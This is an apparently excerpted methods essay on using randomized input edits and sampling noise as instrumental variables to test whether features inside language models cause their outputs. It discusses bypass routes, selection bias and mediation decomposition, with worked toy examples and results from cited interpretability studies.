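With b = 0.5, g = 0 and k = 1, the feature affects the output and there is no bypass. Since C = A − Z, the output is

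Y = 0.5A + (A − Z) = 1.5A − Z

Y still depends on Z at any fixed value of A. The regression slope is 1, as before, and in the four reviews the residuals average −0.5 for the positive word and 0.5 for the negative one. The residual test fails, so the method is inconclusive even though A causes Y. The Wald ratio would still give the correct effect here, but it relies on the exclusion assumption.

The general case shows what the residual test measures. Add a term D to Y for any part of the text that affects only the output. The regression slope is still b + (g + k)/2, and the residuals are

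((g − k)/2) × (Z − C) + D

The effect b has dropped out, so the residual test does not measure b directly. The test passes if g = k. In the expected case, both are zero because there is no bypass and no common cause. The edit can then change Y only through A, so the output test shows whether b differs from zero. An ordinary regression of Y on A would also give the correct effect in this case.

The residual test also passes if g and k are equal but not zero, even when b = 0. The faithfulness assumption rules out such a coincidence, which Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues note is very unlikely if the effect strengths are arbitrary. In a network, however, g and k can be equal for a systematic reason. Suppose the model stores the sentiment of a review at two token positions, and later layers use only the second copy. Both copies equal Z + C, so a readout of the first passes all three tests without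 affecting anything. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues mention the equivalent problem in the brain, where perfectly correlated sources trivially satisfy the last condition.

### The test for a language model

To test the sentiment feature, a researcher could take 2,000 product reviews that each have a gap for one adjective and end in "Overall the product was very". A coin toss for each review decides whether "sturdy" or "flimsy" goes in the gap. Each review appears only once, because the algorithm assumes independent trials, and two versions of the same review are not independent.

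The feature A is the sentiment readout at a middle layer, taken at a token after the gap, such as the period that ends the sentence. The researcher should choose its direction beforehand, using other texts, because a search through many directions will find some that pass the tests by chance. Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues suggest searching for a weighted combination of measurements that passes the tests, which carries this risk. The output Y is the logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad". Logits are better than probabilities, which level off near 0 and 1 and so are less likely to follow a straight line.

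The reviews should differ both before and after the period. Text after the period can affect Y but not A, so it supplies the independent term D. Text before it makes A vary between reviews with the same adjective. Without that variation, the adjective could be inferred from A, and the residual test would pass whether or not the feature had any effect.

The value of some features shows, almost by definition, which edit was made. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the prompt "one deer", where the token "deer" may carry a feature for the singular. Because "deer" is also the plural form, this feature would have to come from "one", and changing "one" to "two" would be a natural edit. But if the feature only switches between singular and plural, it is a copy of the edit. Sentiment is a better candidate because it comes in degrees.

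Even for sentiment, the text before the period can also be a common cause of A and Y, so the test can be conclusive only if this text affects the output almost entirely through the feature.

Grosse-Wentrup and colleagues recommend at least 30 trials for each value of the stimulus, but it is easy to run a language model on more prompts, and more prompts make a positive result safer. Suppose the feature has no effect and there is a weak bypass, so that Y = 0.2Z + D, where D has variance 1. The residual test should fail. With 200 reviews and a threshold of 0.25, even a linear test designed for this kind of dependence would miss it about one time in five. With 2,000 reviews, the linear test would almost never miss it. The kernel test is designed to detect every kind of dependence, so it is usually less sensitive to any particular kind.

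The edit's effect through paths that bypass the feature is rarely exactly zero, so with enough reviews almost any feature will fail the residual test. The researcher should therefore report the size of the remaining dependence as well as its p-value.

The results have the following meanings:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| The edit does not predict the feature | The edit is unsuitable or too weak, so the researcher should choose another |
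| The edit predicts the feature but not the output | Evidence against an effect, unless different routes cancel or the sample is too small |
| The edit predicts both, and the residuals depend on the edit or the feature | No verdict, because the cause may be a bypass, the context or a curved relation |
| The edit predicts both, and the residuals are independent of the edit and the feature | Evidence that the feature affects the output, unless it copies the edit or another feature |

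Only the second row is evidence against A affecting Y. If A did affect Y, an edit that changed A would normally change Y too.

The researcher can check the procedure by swapping A and Y and rerunning it on many features. Since Y cannot affect A, every positive result after the swap is an error. Many such errors would suggest that the sample is too small or that many features are near copies of the output. Running the test on random directions at the same layer would show how often a direction passes without any prior reason to think it matters.

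### Earlier uses of instruments on neural networks

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have run this test on a language model's activations. One reason may be that interpretability researchers can usually change the activations directly. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) is typical. It selects candidate features from ordinary model outputs, says that this does not establish causality, and then tests the features by adding vectors to the residual stream.

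The most closely related study, *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025), concerns search engines. Neural retrievers score how relevant a document is to a query, and they often score text rewritten by a language model above the human original. The paper tests whether this happens because the rewritten text has lower perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict it more easily. The instrument was whether a human or a language model had written the document, the cause was the document's perplexity, and the outcome was the retriever's score. With a single binary instrument, the method gives the Wald ratio. Across six retrievers and three datasets, 16 of the 18 estimates were negative, meaning that lower perplexity raised the score, and 10 of these were statistically significant.

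Perplexity here is a property of the text, computed by a separate model, and not a feature of the retriever's activations. Wang and colleagues also assumed exclusion in their causal graph, which later work makes doubtful. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that rewritten passages also use more specific words and are often shorter, so rewriting could change the score in other ways. The correlations between perplexity and score were tiny, from −0.033 to −0.021, across about 57.6 million query-document pairs. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) measured perplexity with the retrievers' own encoders and found that it agreed with relevance at a rate near chance. Rewriting does raise many retrievers' scores, but these results leave it unclear how much of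 the increase comes from perplexity.

In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) used instruments with concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict concepts that people can understand, such as the color of a bird's back, and then use them to predict a label, such as its species. Human annotations of the concepts can be wrong because of lighting or an obstructed view. Before training, they used the species label as an instrument and replaced each annotation with the average for the species. On a dataset of 11,788 bird photographs, this put the correct species among the top five predictions for 49.3 percent of images, up from 39.5 percent. Their method corrects the training data and does not test whether a feature in a trained network affects its output.

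Kim, Lee and Ro (2023), in *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network*, used the internal activations of image classifiers under attack from adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes that cause mistakes. Their instrument was the difference that the attack makes to the activations at a middle layer. They argued that this difference carries no relevant information without the original image's features, but they did not test that claim. The instrument is also far from random, because an attacker normally designs the changes for a particular image to alter the network's prediction.

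*OrthoFormer* (Luo, 2026) introduces a transformer that uses hidden states from several steps back as instruments for the most recent one. A lasting hidden influence affects both old and new states, so exogeneity holds only approximately. Using older states reduces the resulting bias but weakens the instrument. In Luo's experiments, all on synthetic data, a standard measure of instrument strength fell about tenfold for every two additional steps back. A randomized word swap avoids this trade-off.

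## When input edits are exogenous and when they are not

Exogeneity is the easiest of the three conditions to meet in a network, because the researcher can randomize the edit. But some common ways of choosing prompts and edits undo the randomization. The problem is harder when the model generates text, because its outputs become part of its later inputs.

### Random assignment and paired prompts

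A coin toss makes the edit independent of the context on average. In a small sample, though, the positive word may happen to land in the friendlier reviews. The toy model shows how much this matters. Suppose exclusion holds, Z and C have equal variances, and their correlation in the data is r. Then

Wald ratio = b + k × r / (1 + r)

With 100 reviews, r is typically about 0.1 away from zero. If r is 0.1, b is 0.5 and k is 1, the ratio is 0.59 instead of 0.5. With 10,000 reviews, the typical error shrinks to about 0.01.

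Running every review twice, once with each word, removes even this error. The two versions have the same C, so subtracting one from the other leaves

change in A = 2

change in Y = 2b + 2g

The context cancels, so the ratio is b + g for every pair. In the four reviews from the first section, changing the word in the friendly review raises A from 0 to 2 and Y from 1 to 2. In the hostile review, it raises A from −2 to 0 and Y from −2 to −1, so the ratio is 0.5 in both pairs.

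A researcher can run a network with fixed weights on the same prompt as often as they like, so they can test each prompt with each of the two words being compared. A doctor cannot do the equivalent, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it. Pairing the prompts this way makes random assignment unnecessary, since both words appear in exactly the same contexts. If the output differs within a pair, the edit caused the difference, and the only open question is whether it did so through the feature.

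### Keeping only correct answers

Researchers often discard prompts that the model gets wrong, because they want to study how it succeeds. Discarding them can make the input edits no longer exogenous, even if the edits were assigned at random.

Let Z and C be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Suppose the model's answer counts as correct when Z + C is at least 0. Of the four equally common combinations, the filter removes only the one in which both are −1. In the remaining three, Z and C each have a mean of 1/3, and the mean of their product is −1/3. This gives

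Cov(Z, C) = −1/3 − 1/9 = −4/9

Var(Z) = Var(C) = 1 − 1/9 = 8/9

correlation = −0.5

Correctness is a collider because both the edit and the context affect it. Among the prompts that remain, a negative word always comes with a friendly review, since otherwise the model would have failed. With b = 0.5 and k = 1, the Wald ratio is −0.5, so the feature appears to lower the output even though it raises it. If the feature had no effect at all, the ratio would be −1.

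The problem is filtering on a result that the edit can change. A researcher can first run each review with a neutral word, keep the reviews that the model answers correctly, and only then toss the coin. The filter then depends only on the context, so the edit remains exogenous. Another option is to keep or drop both versions of a review together. In the example, only the friendly review passes with both words, and its ratio is still 0.5.

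Even a safe filter changes which prompts the result describes. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured how much this matters in tests of written reasoning. They gave models arithmetic problems made of linked steps, changed one intermediate value, and checked whether the model's answer changed to the new correct one. Let R be 1 if it did and 0 if not, and let K be 1 if the model had solved the original problem and 0 if not. The average of R among solved problems is E[RK]/E[K], so the gap between that average and the average over all problems is

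E[RK]/E[K] − E[R] = Cov(R, K) / P(K = 1)

GLM-5.3 solved 51.5 percent of 1,000 problems. Its answer changed correctly in 50.7 percent of all cases and in 58.1 percent of the cases where it had solved the original. Pan and Pan measured correctness on the unedited problem, so this gap of 7.4 points doesn't come from faulty randomization. Some of it arises because problems that are easier to solve are also easier to solve again after a change. Differences in the number of steps that could be edited accounted for 43 percent of the gap, and the rest remains unexplained. Three other models that made some mistakes also had positive gaps, of 1.6 to 6.0 points, though two of these were small enough to be due to chance.

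Pan and Pan also looked at how 18 papers choose the cases they report. Some analyses keep only correct answers, and another keeps only questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. Pan and Pan did not sample the papers to estimate how common such filters are, but the examples show that similar scores can come from different sets of prompts.

### Edits that depend on the context

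An edit can also stop being exogenous before the model runs. Suppose a researcher asks an assistant to add a natural-sounding adjective to each review. The assistant will tend to write "sturdy" in friendly reviews and "flimsy" in hostile ones. If the word matches the tone 80 percent of the time, Z and C have a correlation of 0.6, and the Wald ratio is 0.88 instead of 0.5.

A researcher can make the choice of edit exogenous by preparing both versions of each review and tossing a coin to decide which to use, since the toss does not depend on the context. The researcher should then treat the result of the toss as Z, because the wording may still vary with the context and so is not the same treatment in every review.

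*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes injected errors in written reasoning as an instrumental variable. The method takes the beginning of a solution, has a language model continue it with a specified type of error, and has a model judge whether the original or the altered continuation follows better. In one example about a right triangle, the original continuation correctly finds a side of length √51, while the altered one confuses two sides and gets 10. A researcher could choose the type of error at random, but the text of the error depends on the problem, so the method is better described as a paired comparison than as an instrument. The comparison still controls for context, because both continuations follow the same beginning.

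*Causal Intervention Improves Implicit Sentiment Analysis* (2022) proposes random edits to a sentence as an instrument for estimating the sentence's effect on its predicted sentiment. The edits swap, delete or insert words, or replace some with synonyms, and they are exogenous because they are chosen at random. The paper states that they obviously affect the prediction only through the altered sentence, but this does not make them an instrument for a particular feature, because deleting a word can change many features at once.

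Searching for an effective edit causes a different problem. If a researcher picks the word that most changes the output for each prompt, the choice depends on both the context and the output. Searching for one swap to use on every prompt can also mislead when the prompts are not paired. Suppose a researcher tries 100 swaps that have no effect, each on 200 reviews, and the output has a standard deviation of 1. Chance alone will make the best swap appear to raise the output by about 0.35. Testing that swap on new reviews removes this error, but the search still tends to favor swaps that reach the output through the bypass.

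Text that people wrote for their own purposes is the hardest case, because no experimenter assigned the words. Buyers who call a product sturdy usually like it, so the word tends to appear alongside other praise. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates of the effects of text can be badly biased because the same text carries both the property of interest and information about everything that accompanies it. The paper's method adjusts for the accompanying information. A researcher with access to a network can avoid the problem by changing one word in each of a set of natural reviews, which keeps the contexts realistic and makes the edit exogenous.

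### When the output becomes input

So far, the output Y has been a set of scores from a single forward pass. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe with a causal graph how a model writes a longer reply. At each step t:

1. The network reads the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. The feature A(t) is one of the quantities it computes on the way.
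2. A sampler combines these probabilities with random noise U(t) to choose a token T(t).
3. The program adds the token to the text, and the next step begins.

The part of the graph that concerns the feature is

A(t) → T(t) → A(t+1) → T(t+1)

The earlier text also has arrows to all of these variables because it stays in the input. In a reply about a kettle, a high sentiment readout may make the word "good" more likely, and that word may raise the readout at later positions.

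This graph has no loops, because every arrow points forward in time. A loop appears when a researcher averages the feature and the output over the whole reply. Li, Duan and Li (2024), in *Discovery and inference of possibly bi-directional causal relationships with invalid instrumental variables*, explain that supply and demand often look as if they cause each other at once for the same reason, because the available figures cover long periods that hide the faster interactions. A simple version of such a model is

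A = Z + dY + C

Y = bA + kC

Let Z be a randomized edit to the prompt, b the effect of the feature on the output, and d the effect of the output on the feature. Dividing Cov(Y, Z) by Cov(A, Z) still gives b, but the reverse ratio, Cov(A, Z) divided by Cov(Y, Z), gives 1/b, which does not depend on d. If b = 0.5 and d = 0.4, the reverse ratio is 2 instead of 0.4. It fails to recover d because the edit acts directly on the feature, which violates exclusion in that direction. Li and colleagues note that the usual rules for working with a set of possibly invalid instruments cannot hold in both directions at once.

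A randomized edit to the prompt remains exogenous when the model writes a reply, but the words in the reply are not exogenous, because earlier features and the context influenced them. Comparing replies that contain "good" with replies that contain "bad" is therefore confounded in the same way as comparing reviews that people wrote.

### Sampling noise as an instrument

The sampler's noise can solve this problem for the effect of the output on later features. The argument below is a derivation from the graph of Chatzi and colleagues, who do not discuss instruments. With T(t) as the cause and A(t+1) as the outcome, the noise U(t) meets all three conditions:

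- Relevance: the noise helps decide which token the sampler chooses, unless one token is certain.
- Exogeneity: a random number generator produces the noise, so it is independent of the prompt and of everything the network computed before.
- Exclusion: the network never receives the noise. It receives only the chosen token, and the next step uses fresh noise.

Exclusion is usually the condition most in doubt, but here the program that runs the model guarantees it.

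Suppose the model writes "good" with a probability of 80 percent in a friendly context (C = 1) and 20 percent in a hostile one (C = −1), and otherwise writes "bad". The two contexts are equally common. Let T be 1 for "good" and 0 for "bad", and let the later feature be T + C, so that the token's true effect is 1. The feature's average is 2.2 higher in replies with "good" than in replies with "bad", which is more than the true effect because "good" appears mostly in friendly contexts.

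The sampler draws a number U between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and writes "good" if U is below that context's probability. *Heads or Tails* (2025) treats the random numbers in a language model as outside variables of this kind. Splitting the replies by the value of U gives these shares of "good":

| Random number | Friendly context | Hostile context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 100% | 40% | 70% |
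| 0.5 or above | 60% | 0% | 30% |

The two rows have the same mix of contexts, so the average of the later feature differs between them only because of the token. The rows differ by 0.4 in the share of "good" and by 0.4 in the average of the later feature, so the Wald ratio is 1, which is the true effect.

If a researcher can rerun the model, an even simpler option is to hold the text fixed, sample the next token many times, and compare the later features. The token is then random within a single context, so no ratio is needed.

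The argument depends on treating the token itself as the cause. If the researcher records only whether the token was positive, the noise may also determine whether it is "good" or "superb", and those two words can affect the feature differently. The noise would then affect the feature in a way that the recorded variable doesn't capture.

Sampling noise is often a weak instrument, because language models usually give one next token nearly all the probability. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is zero when one token is certain. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote its own chat replies, the median entropy was 0.02 nats. If only two tokens were possible, the less likely one would have a probability of about 0.3 percent at that entropy. A researcher can get more variation by using positions where the entropy is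 higher, or by raising the temperature, which evens out the probabilities. At a temperature of zero, sampling adds no noise, so it can't serve as an instrument.

The same noise cannot be used to test the opposite direction, from the feature A(t) to the output T(t), because U(t) enters after the network has computed A(t). It does change the next feature, A(t+1), through the chosen token. But the token stays in the text, and attention can carry its influence to the next output, T(t+1), without passing through A(t+1). For estimating the effect of A(t+1) on T(t+1), sampling noise is therefore equivalent to a randomized input edit and may violate the exclusion restriction in the same way.

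Noise also complicates paired prompts, because the two replies may differ by chance as well as because of the edit. One solution is to use the same noise for both. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and reuse it after changing a token. In their example, a model says its favorite color is blue, the color of the sea. When "blue" is changed to "purple", the reply continues with the color of lavender if the original noise is reused, but might continue with an unrelated remark if the noise is fresh. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) likewise records the noise and replays it after changing the prompt. When only the finished text is available, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) gives a way to infer noise that could have produced it.

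Different samplers can produce the same probabilities but respond differently to an edit, so what a particular reply "would have been" depends partly on the sampler. The edit's average effect is the same for all of these samplers, because they produce the same distribution of replies for each version of the prompt. Using the same random noise for both versions can make the estimate of that effect more precise.

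### How models react to their own text

Several recent studies have changed the text that a model takes to be its own. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Accuracy fell over many turns, possibly because the conversation grew long or because earlier mistakes led to later ones. To separate these two explanations, they wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the history had no errors. Qwen3 models that reason before each answer were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

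The researchers set the error rate, so it cannot merely reflect how hard the problems are. Results from filtered answers need more caution. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that more than 75 percent of seven models' wrong answers to a set of hard science questions repeated a mistake already in the conversation. This figure covers only wrong answers, so it doesn't show how often a mistake in the conversation causes a wrong answer. *Contextual Drag* (2026) examines cases where a model correctly recognized that an earlier draft was wrong. Some models still did much worse than without the draft, while others partly recovered or did better. Whether a model recognizes the error depends on the draft and the problem, so these cases may differ from the rest in other ways.

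Models can also react to the fact that they did not write the text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted statements into a model's side of a conversation that contradicted its usual preferences, such as a preference for blockbuster games in place of indie ones. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of these insertions as not its own, depending on their location, and never said this about text it had written. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, it returned to its usual preference in 49 percent of cases, often without identifying the insertion.

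Asvin G. and Lindsey found a related effect in next-token probabilities. They had five models each read answers to the same 20 questions, some written by that model and some by the others. Every model was more certain of the next token when reading its own answers. The version of Llama before chat training showed no such difference.

An inserted statement can therefore be exogenous and still measure the wrong effect, because a model may treat text it didn't write differently from its own. Tokens that the sampler draws avoid this problem, since the model could have written them. Asvin G. and Lindsey ran an experiment close to this design. They held the text fixed, added one token from different ranks of the model's own probabilities, and measured how certain the model was about the next token. More surprising tokens made it less certain. Since the context was the same each time, the added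 token must have caused the difference.

When a model uses tools, its output can change a file or a database as well as the text it reads later. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They stopped a model just after it had changed a database, then independently varied whether the change was present and whether the message in the model's history reported success or failure. Two models then continued the task from each version. A success message lowered the task completion rate from 45 to 28 percent when the change was missing, but raised it from 38 to 49 percent when the change was present. A study that edited only the history would have measured one of these effects and missed that the direction depends on the state of the database.

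### Whether written reasoning causes the answer

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who monitor these models want to know whether the answer depends on that reasoning. *CASE* (2026) calls the reasoning faithful if the instruction influences the answer only through it. This is the exclusion condition, with the instruction as the edit, the reasoning as the cause and the answer as the outcome. A researcher who uses the instruction as an instrument therefore has to assume that the reasoning is faithful, which is what the researcher wants to test. *CASE* also notes that the model uses internal states it formed while reading the instruction to produce its answer, so information from the instruction can reach the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

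Researchers therefore usually change the reasoning itself. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) replaced it with random reasoning while keeping the question fixed. In a separate test, they kept the reasoning and changed the question by adding a hint toward a wrong answer. Random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy on multiplication of three-digit numbers from 81.6 to 4 percent. On addition of nine-digit numbers, its accuracy fell only from 99.8 to 99.4 percent, so GPT-4 must have been able to add them without its written steps. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained specifically for reasoning, fell from 99.6 to 27.8 percent on the same addition problems.

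Fu and colleagues called a result ideal when the reasoning had a statistically significant effect on the answer and the hint did not. This was true for 30 percent of model-task combinations with ordinary language models and 63 percent with reasoning models. The label "ideal" is stronger than the test can support, because it depends on finding no significant effect of a single kind of hint, sometimes with only about 200 questions. The instruction could still influence the answer in other ways. Random reasoning is also very unlike anything the model would write, so some of the lost accuracy may come from confusion.

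A more precise test is to change one reasoning step and check whether the model gives the answer that the change implies. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models chains of made-up facts to follow, such as which invented name is linked to which. They then replaced one name in the model's written reasoning with another that led to a different, known answer. Qwen3-4B gave that answer in 88.2 percent of cases. It did so in 76.9 percent of cases when they left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at that step, at one layer, and in 11.3 percent when they replaced activations at a random position.

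The experiments included only runs in which the model had first answered correctly and in the right format. That left 224 of 250 runs for Qwen3-4B but only 120 of 250 for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, whose figure for replaced activations was 54.8 percent. The edits remained exogenous because the filter came before them, but the two models' figures come from different sets of problems.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that editing text overstates how much the model relies on its written steps. The gap could also mean that replacing activations at one layer understates this reliance. The original name can still reach later tokens through the layers below the replacement, whereas editing the text changes the input to every layer.

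## Why input edits reach the output by other routes

A coin toss makes a word swap independent of the rest of the prompt, but it doesn't limit which activations the swap changes. Swapping "sturdy" for "flimsy" lowers the sentiment readout and changes many other activations too. If later layers use any of those others to compute whether the output is "good" or "bad", the exclusion restriction fails, and the Wald ratio includes effects that don't pass through the feature.

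### Routes around a feature

Replacing even an unimportant word changes many internal features. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) replaced words that mattered little in 1,000 short prompts, such as the name "Maya" with "Olivia" in a sentence about buying concert tickets. They then compared which sparse autoencoder components were active at a token that was the same in both versions. On average, about 13 percent of the components active after the swap had not been active before, and an equal share had switched off. Some of these changes may be tiny, because they counted any nonzero component as active. But replacing an adjective that sets the tone of a review probably changes more than replacing a name does.

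Attention can carry information about the new word directly to the position where the model makes its prediction. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs works largely through "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token makes some next token more likely after the current one. In the review, a head at the final "very" could attend to "flimsy" and raise the score of "bad". This requires only an association between the two words, not a representation of how positive the review is. Larger models can do the same, because whatever an early head writes at the last position stays in the residual stream.

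Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer removes it. Some components seem to remove information, but the architecture does not require any of them to. A component at layer 20 can therefore read what layer 2 wrote, regardless of what the feature at layer 10 does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the architecture of a transformer gives every component a bypass, which for an attention head includes the other heads in its layer. A feature that is a projection on one direction has an even wider bypass, which includes every other direction at the same layer and position, and all the other positions.

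Several recent designs add more routes. Google's two smallest Gemma 4 models use per-layer embeddings (*Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026), which feed information about the input tokens into the middle layers (*EmbeddingGemma 2*, 2026). The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has a memory module called Engram at its second and fifteenth layers. Engram looks up stored vectors for short sequences of input tokens and adds them to the stream. A gate scales each vector according to how well it fits the model's current state (*Let the Gate Decide*, 2026). *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies a similar lookup.

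A different change, attention residuals, replaces the running sum of layer outputs with a weighted mix. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

input(l) = α(0) × token embedding + α(1) × output(1) + … + α(l−1) × output(l−1)

The weights α depend on the token and add up to 1, so a late layer can put most of its weight on the original word. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model that uses a version needing fewer computing resources, in which layers read the summed outputs of earlier blocks.

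### Splitting up the effect of an edit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use definitions from medical statistics to divide the effect of an edit into three parts. They apply these definitions to attention heads and MLPs, but the algebra requires only four outputs and works for any feature that a researcher can set by hand. Y(word, feature) is the output when the word and the feature each take either their "old" value, from the original prompt, or their "new" value, from the edited one. For example, Y(new, old) is the output for the edited prompt when the researcher resets the feature to its original value.

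| Quantity | Definition | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(new, new) − Y(old, old) | Everything the edit changes |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(old, new) − Y(old, old) | Only the feature |
| Pure direct effect (PDE) | Y(new, old) − Y(old, old) | Everything except the feature |
| Interaction (INT) | Y(new, new) − Y(new, old) − Y(old, new) + Y(old, old) | The extra effect of changing both together |

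Adding the last three definitions cancels every term except Y(new, new) and Y(old, old), which gives

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

An effect can come entirely from an interaction. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates certain proteins in the body and then works with them to attack a disease. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins can treat the disease alone, so both pure effects are zero even though the patient recovers.

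Under exclusion, the output depends on the feature's value, not on the word that produced it, so Y(new, old) equals Y(old, old) and Y(new, new) equals Y(old, new). Substituting these into the table makes both PDE and INT zero, so the total effect equals the pure indirect effect.

Papers use the same names for different effects. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) uses "natural indirect effect" for what the table calls PIE. *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis* (2022) uses it for the change that disappears when the researcher resets a component in the edited prompt, which is PIE + INT. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the second usage. McGrath and colleagues use "direct effect" differently, to mean a component's own effect on the output when all other components stay constant.

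### The error in the Wald ratio

For a pair of prompts that differ only in the edit, the Wald ratio is the total effect divided by the change in the feature, written ΔA. The pure effect of the feature, on the same scale, is PIE divided by ΔA. Subtracting one from the other gives

error = (PDE + INT) / ΔA

This formula follows from the decomposition by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, who do not discuss the Wald ratio. With many pairs of prompts, each quantity becomes an average over the pairs.

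The toy model from the first section shows how bad the error can be. Set b = 0, g = 0.5 and k = 0, so that

A = Z + C

Y = 0.5Z

The feature has no effect on the output in this example. Changing Z from −1 to 1 raises A by 2 and Y by 1, so the Wald ratio is 0.5. PIE and INT are both 0 and PDE is 1, so the entire ratio is error.

More data would not help, because a second model gives exactly the same measurements of Z, A, C and Y as the first. Setting b = 0.5, g = 0 and k = −0.5 gives Y = 0.5(Z + C) − 0.5C = 0.5Z, as before, but in this model the feature has a real effect of 0.5 and there is no bypass.

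Interaction adds a second source of error. Suppose

Y = 0.2A + 0.1Z + 0.2AZ

and the edit changes Z from 0 to 1, which also changes A from 0 to 1. The four outputs are:

| Word (Z) | Feature (A) | Output (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is 0.2, the pure direct effect (PDE) is 0.1 and the interaction (INT) is 0.2. The Wald ratio is 0.5, which overstates the feature's pure effect of 0.2 by 0.3.

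Some of that 0.3 is arguably not an error. Raising the feature adds 0.2 to the output when the prompt contains the old word and 0.4 when it contains the new one. A researcher who wants the feature's effect in the edited prompt would count 0.4 as correct. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, likewise argue that this kind of interaction can be informative in medicine, where analysts often treat it as a nuisance. But the Wald ratio of 0.5 is wrong for either prompt, because it includes the direct effect of 0.1.

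Measurements on GPT-2 suggest that, for a small part of a network, nearly all of the instrumental-variable ratio can be error. In one example from *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises this ratio to 13.1. The paper measures effects as proportional increases in the he-to-she ratio, and the average total effect in GPT-2 small across 2,873 prompts was 112.3.

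The study then kept the prompt unchanged and set one neuron at a time to the value it would have had after the edit. These single-neuron effects added up to only 4.0. In the largest version of GPT-2, they added up to 2.9, out of a total effect of 225.2. A Wald ratio computed for a typical neuron would therefore be almost entirely error. The ratio may be much more accurate for a direction that combines many neurons, since changing the top 4 percent of neurons together matched the full effect in GPT-2 small. The researcher would still have to measure how much of the effect goes through that direction.

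### What similar prompts do and do not cure

Interaction depends on how far the edit moves the network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and H is the average second derivative (the Hessian) of the output with respect to the residual stream. The average runs over the states between the four runs. It follows that

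|INT| ≤ (size of δ_M) × (size of δ_B) × (maximum curvature)

Curvature is how quickly the output's slope changes. If the later layers are linear over this range, the interaction is zero, however large the edit. In the example above, the term 0.2AZ has a mixed second derivative of 0.2, and both changes have size 1, so INT is 0.2.

To see how much interaction matters in practice, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in a model in two ways, by PIE and by PIE + INT. The rankings would agree if interaction were negligible. Some of the correlations between them were:

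| Task | Change to the prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a verb that agrees with its subject | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Complete a sentence with the right name | The names swap places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | A gendered word changes | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Give a year later than the one in the prompt | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
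| Complete a sentence with the right name | New names, with none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Complete a sentence with the right name | New names, with none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Give a year later than the one in the prompt | The starting year changes to one ending in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Two heads in GPT-2 small illustrate causes of the disagreement. One of the heads that copy the right name to the output has a PIE of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281. Its contribution is large when the other heads run on the altered prompt and small when they run on the original, which suggests that other parts of the network can do much of the same work. An earlier head that helps detect the repeated name has a PIE of 0.020 and an interaction of 1.062. The model relies on this head for the task, but its PIE is close to zero because the later heads cannot use its output in a prompt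 with no repeated name.

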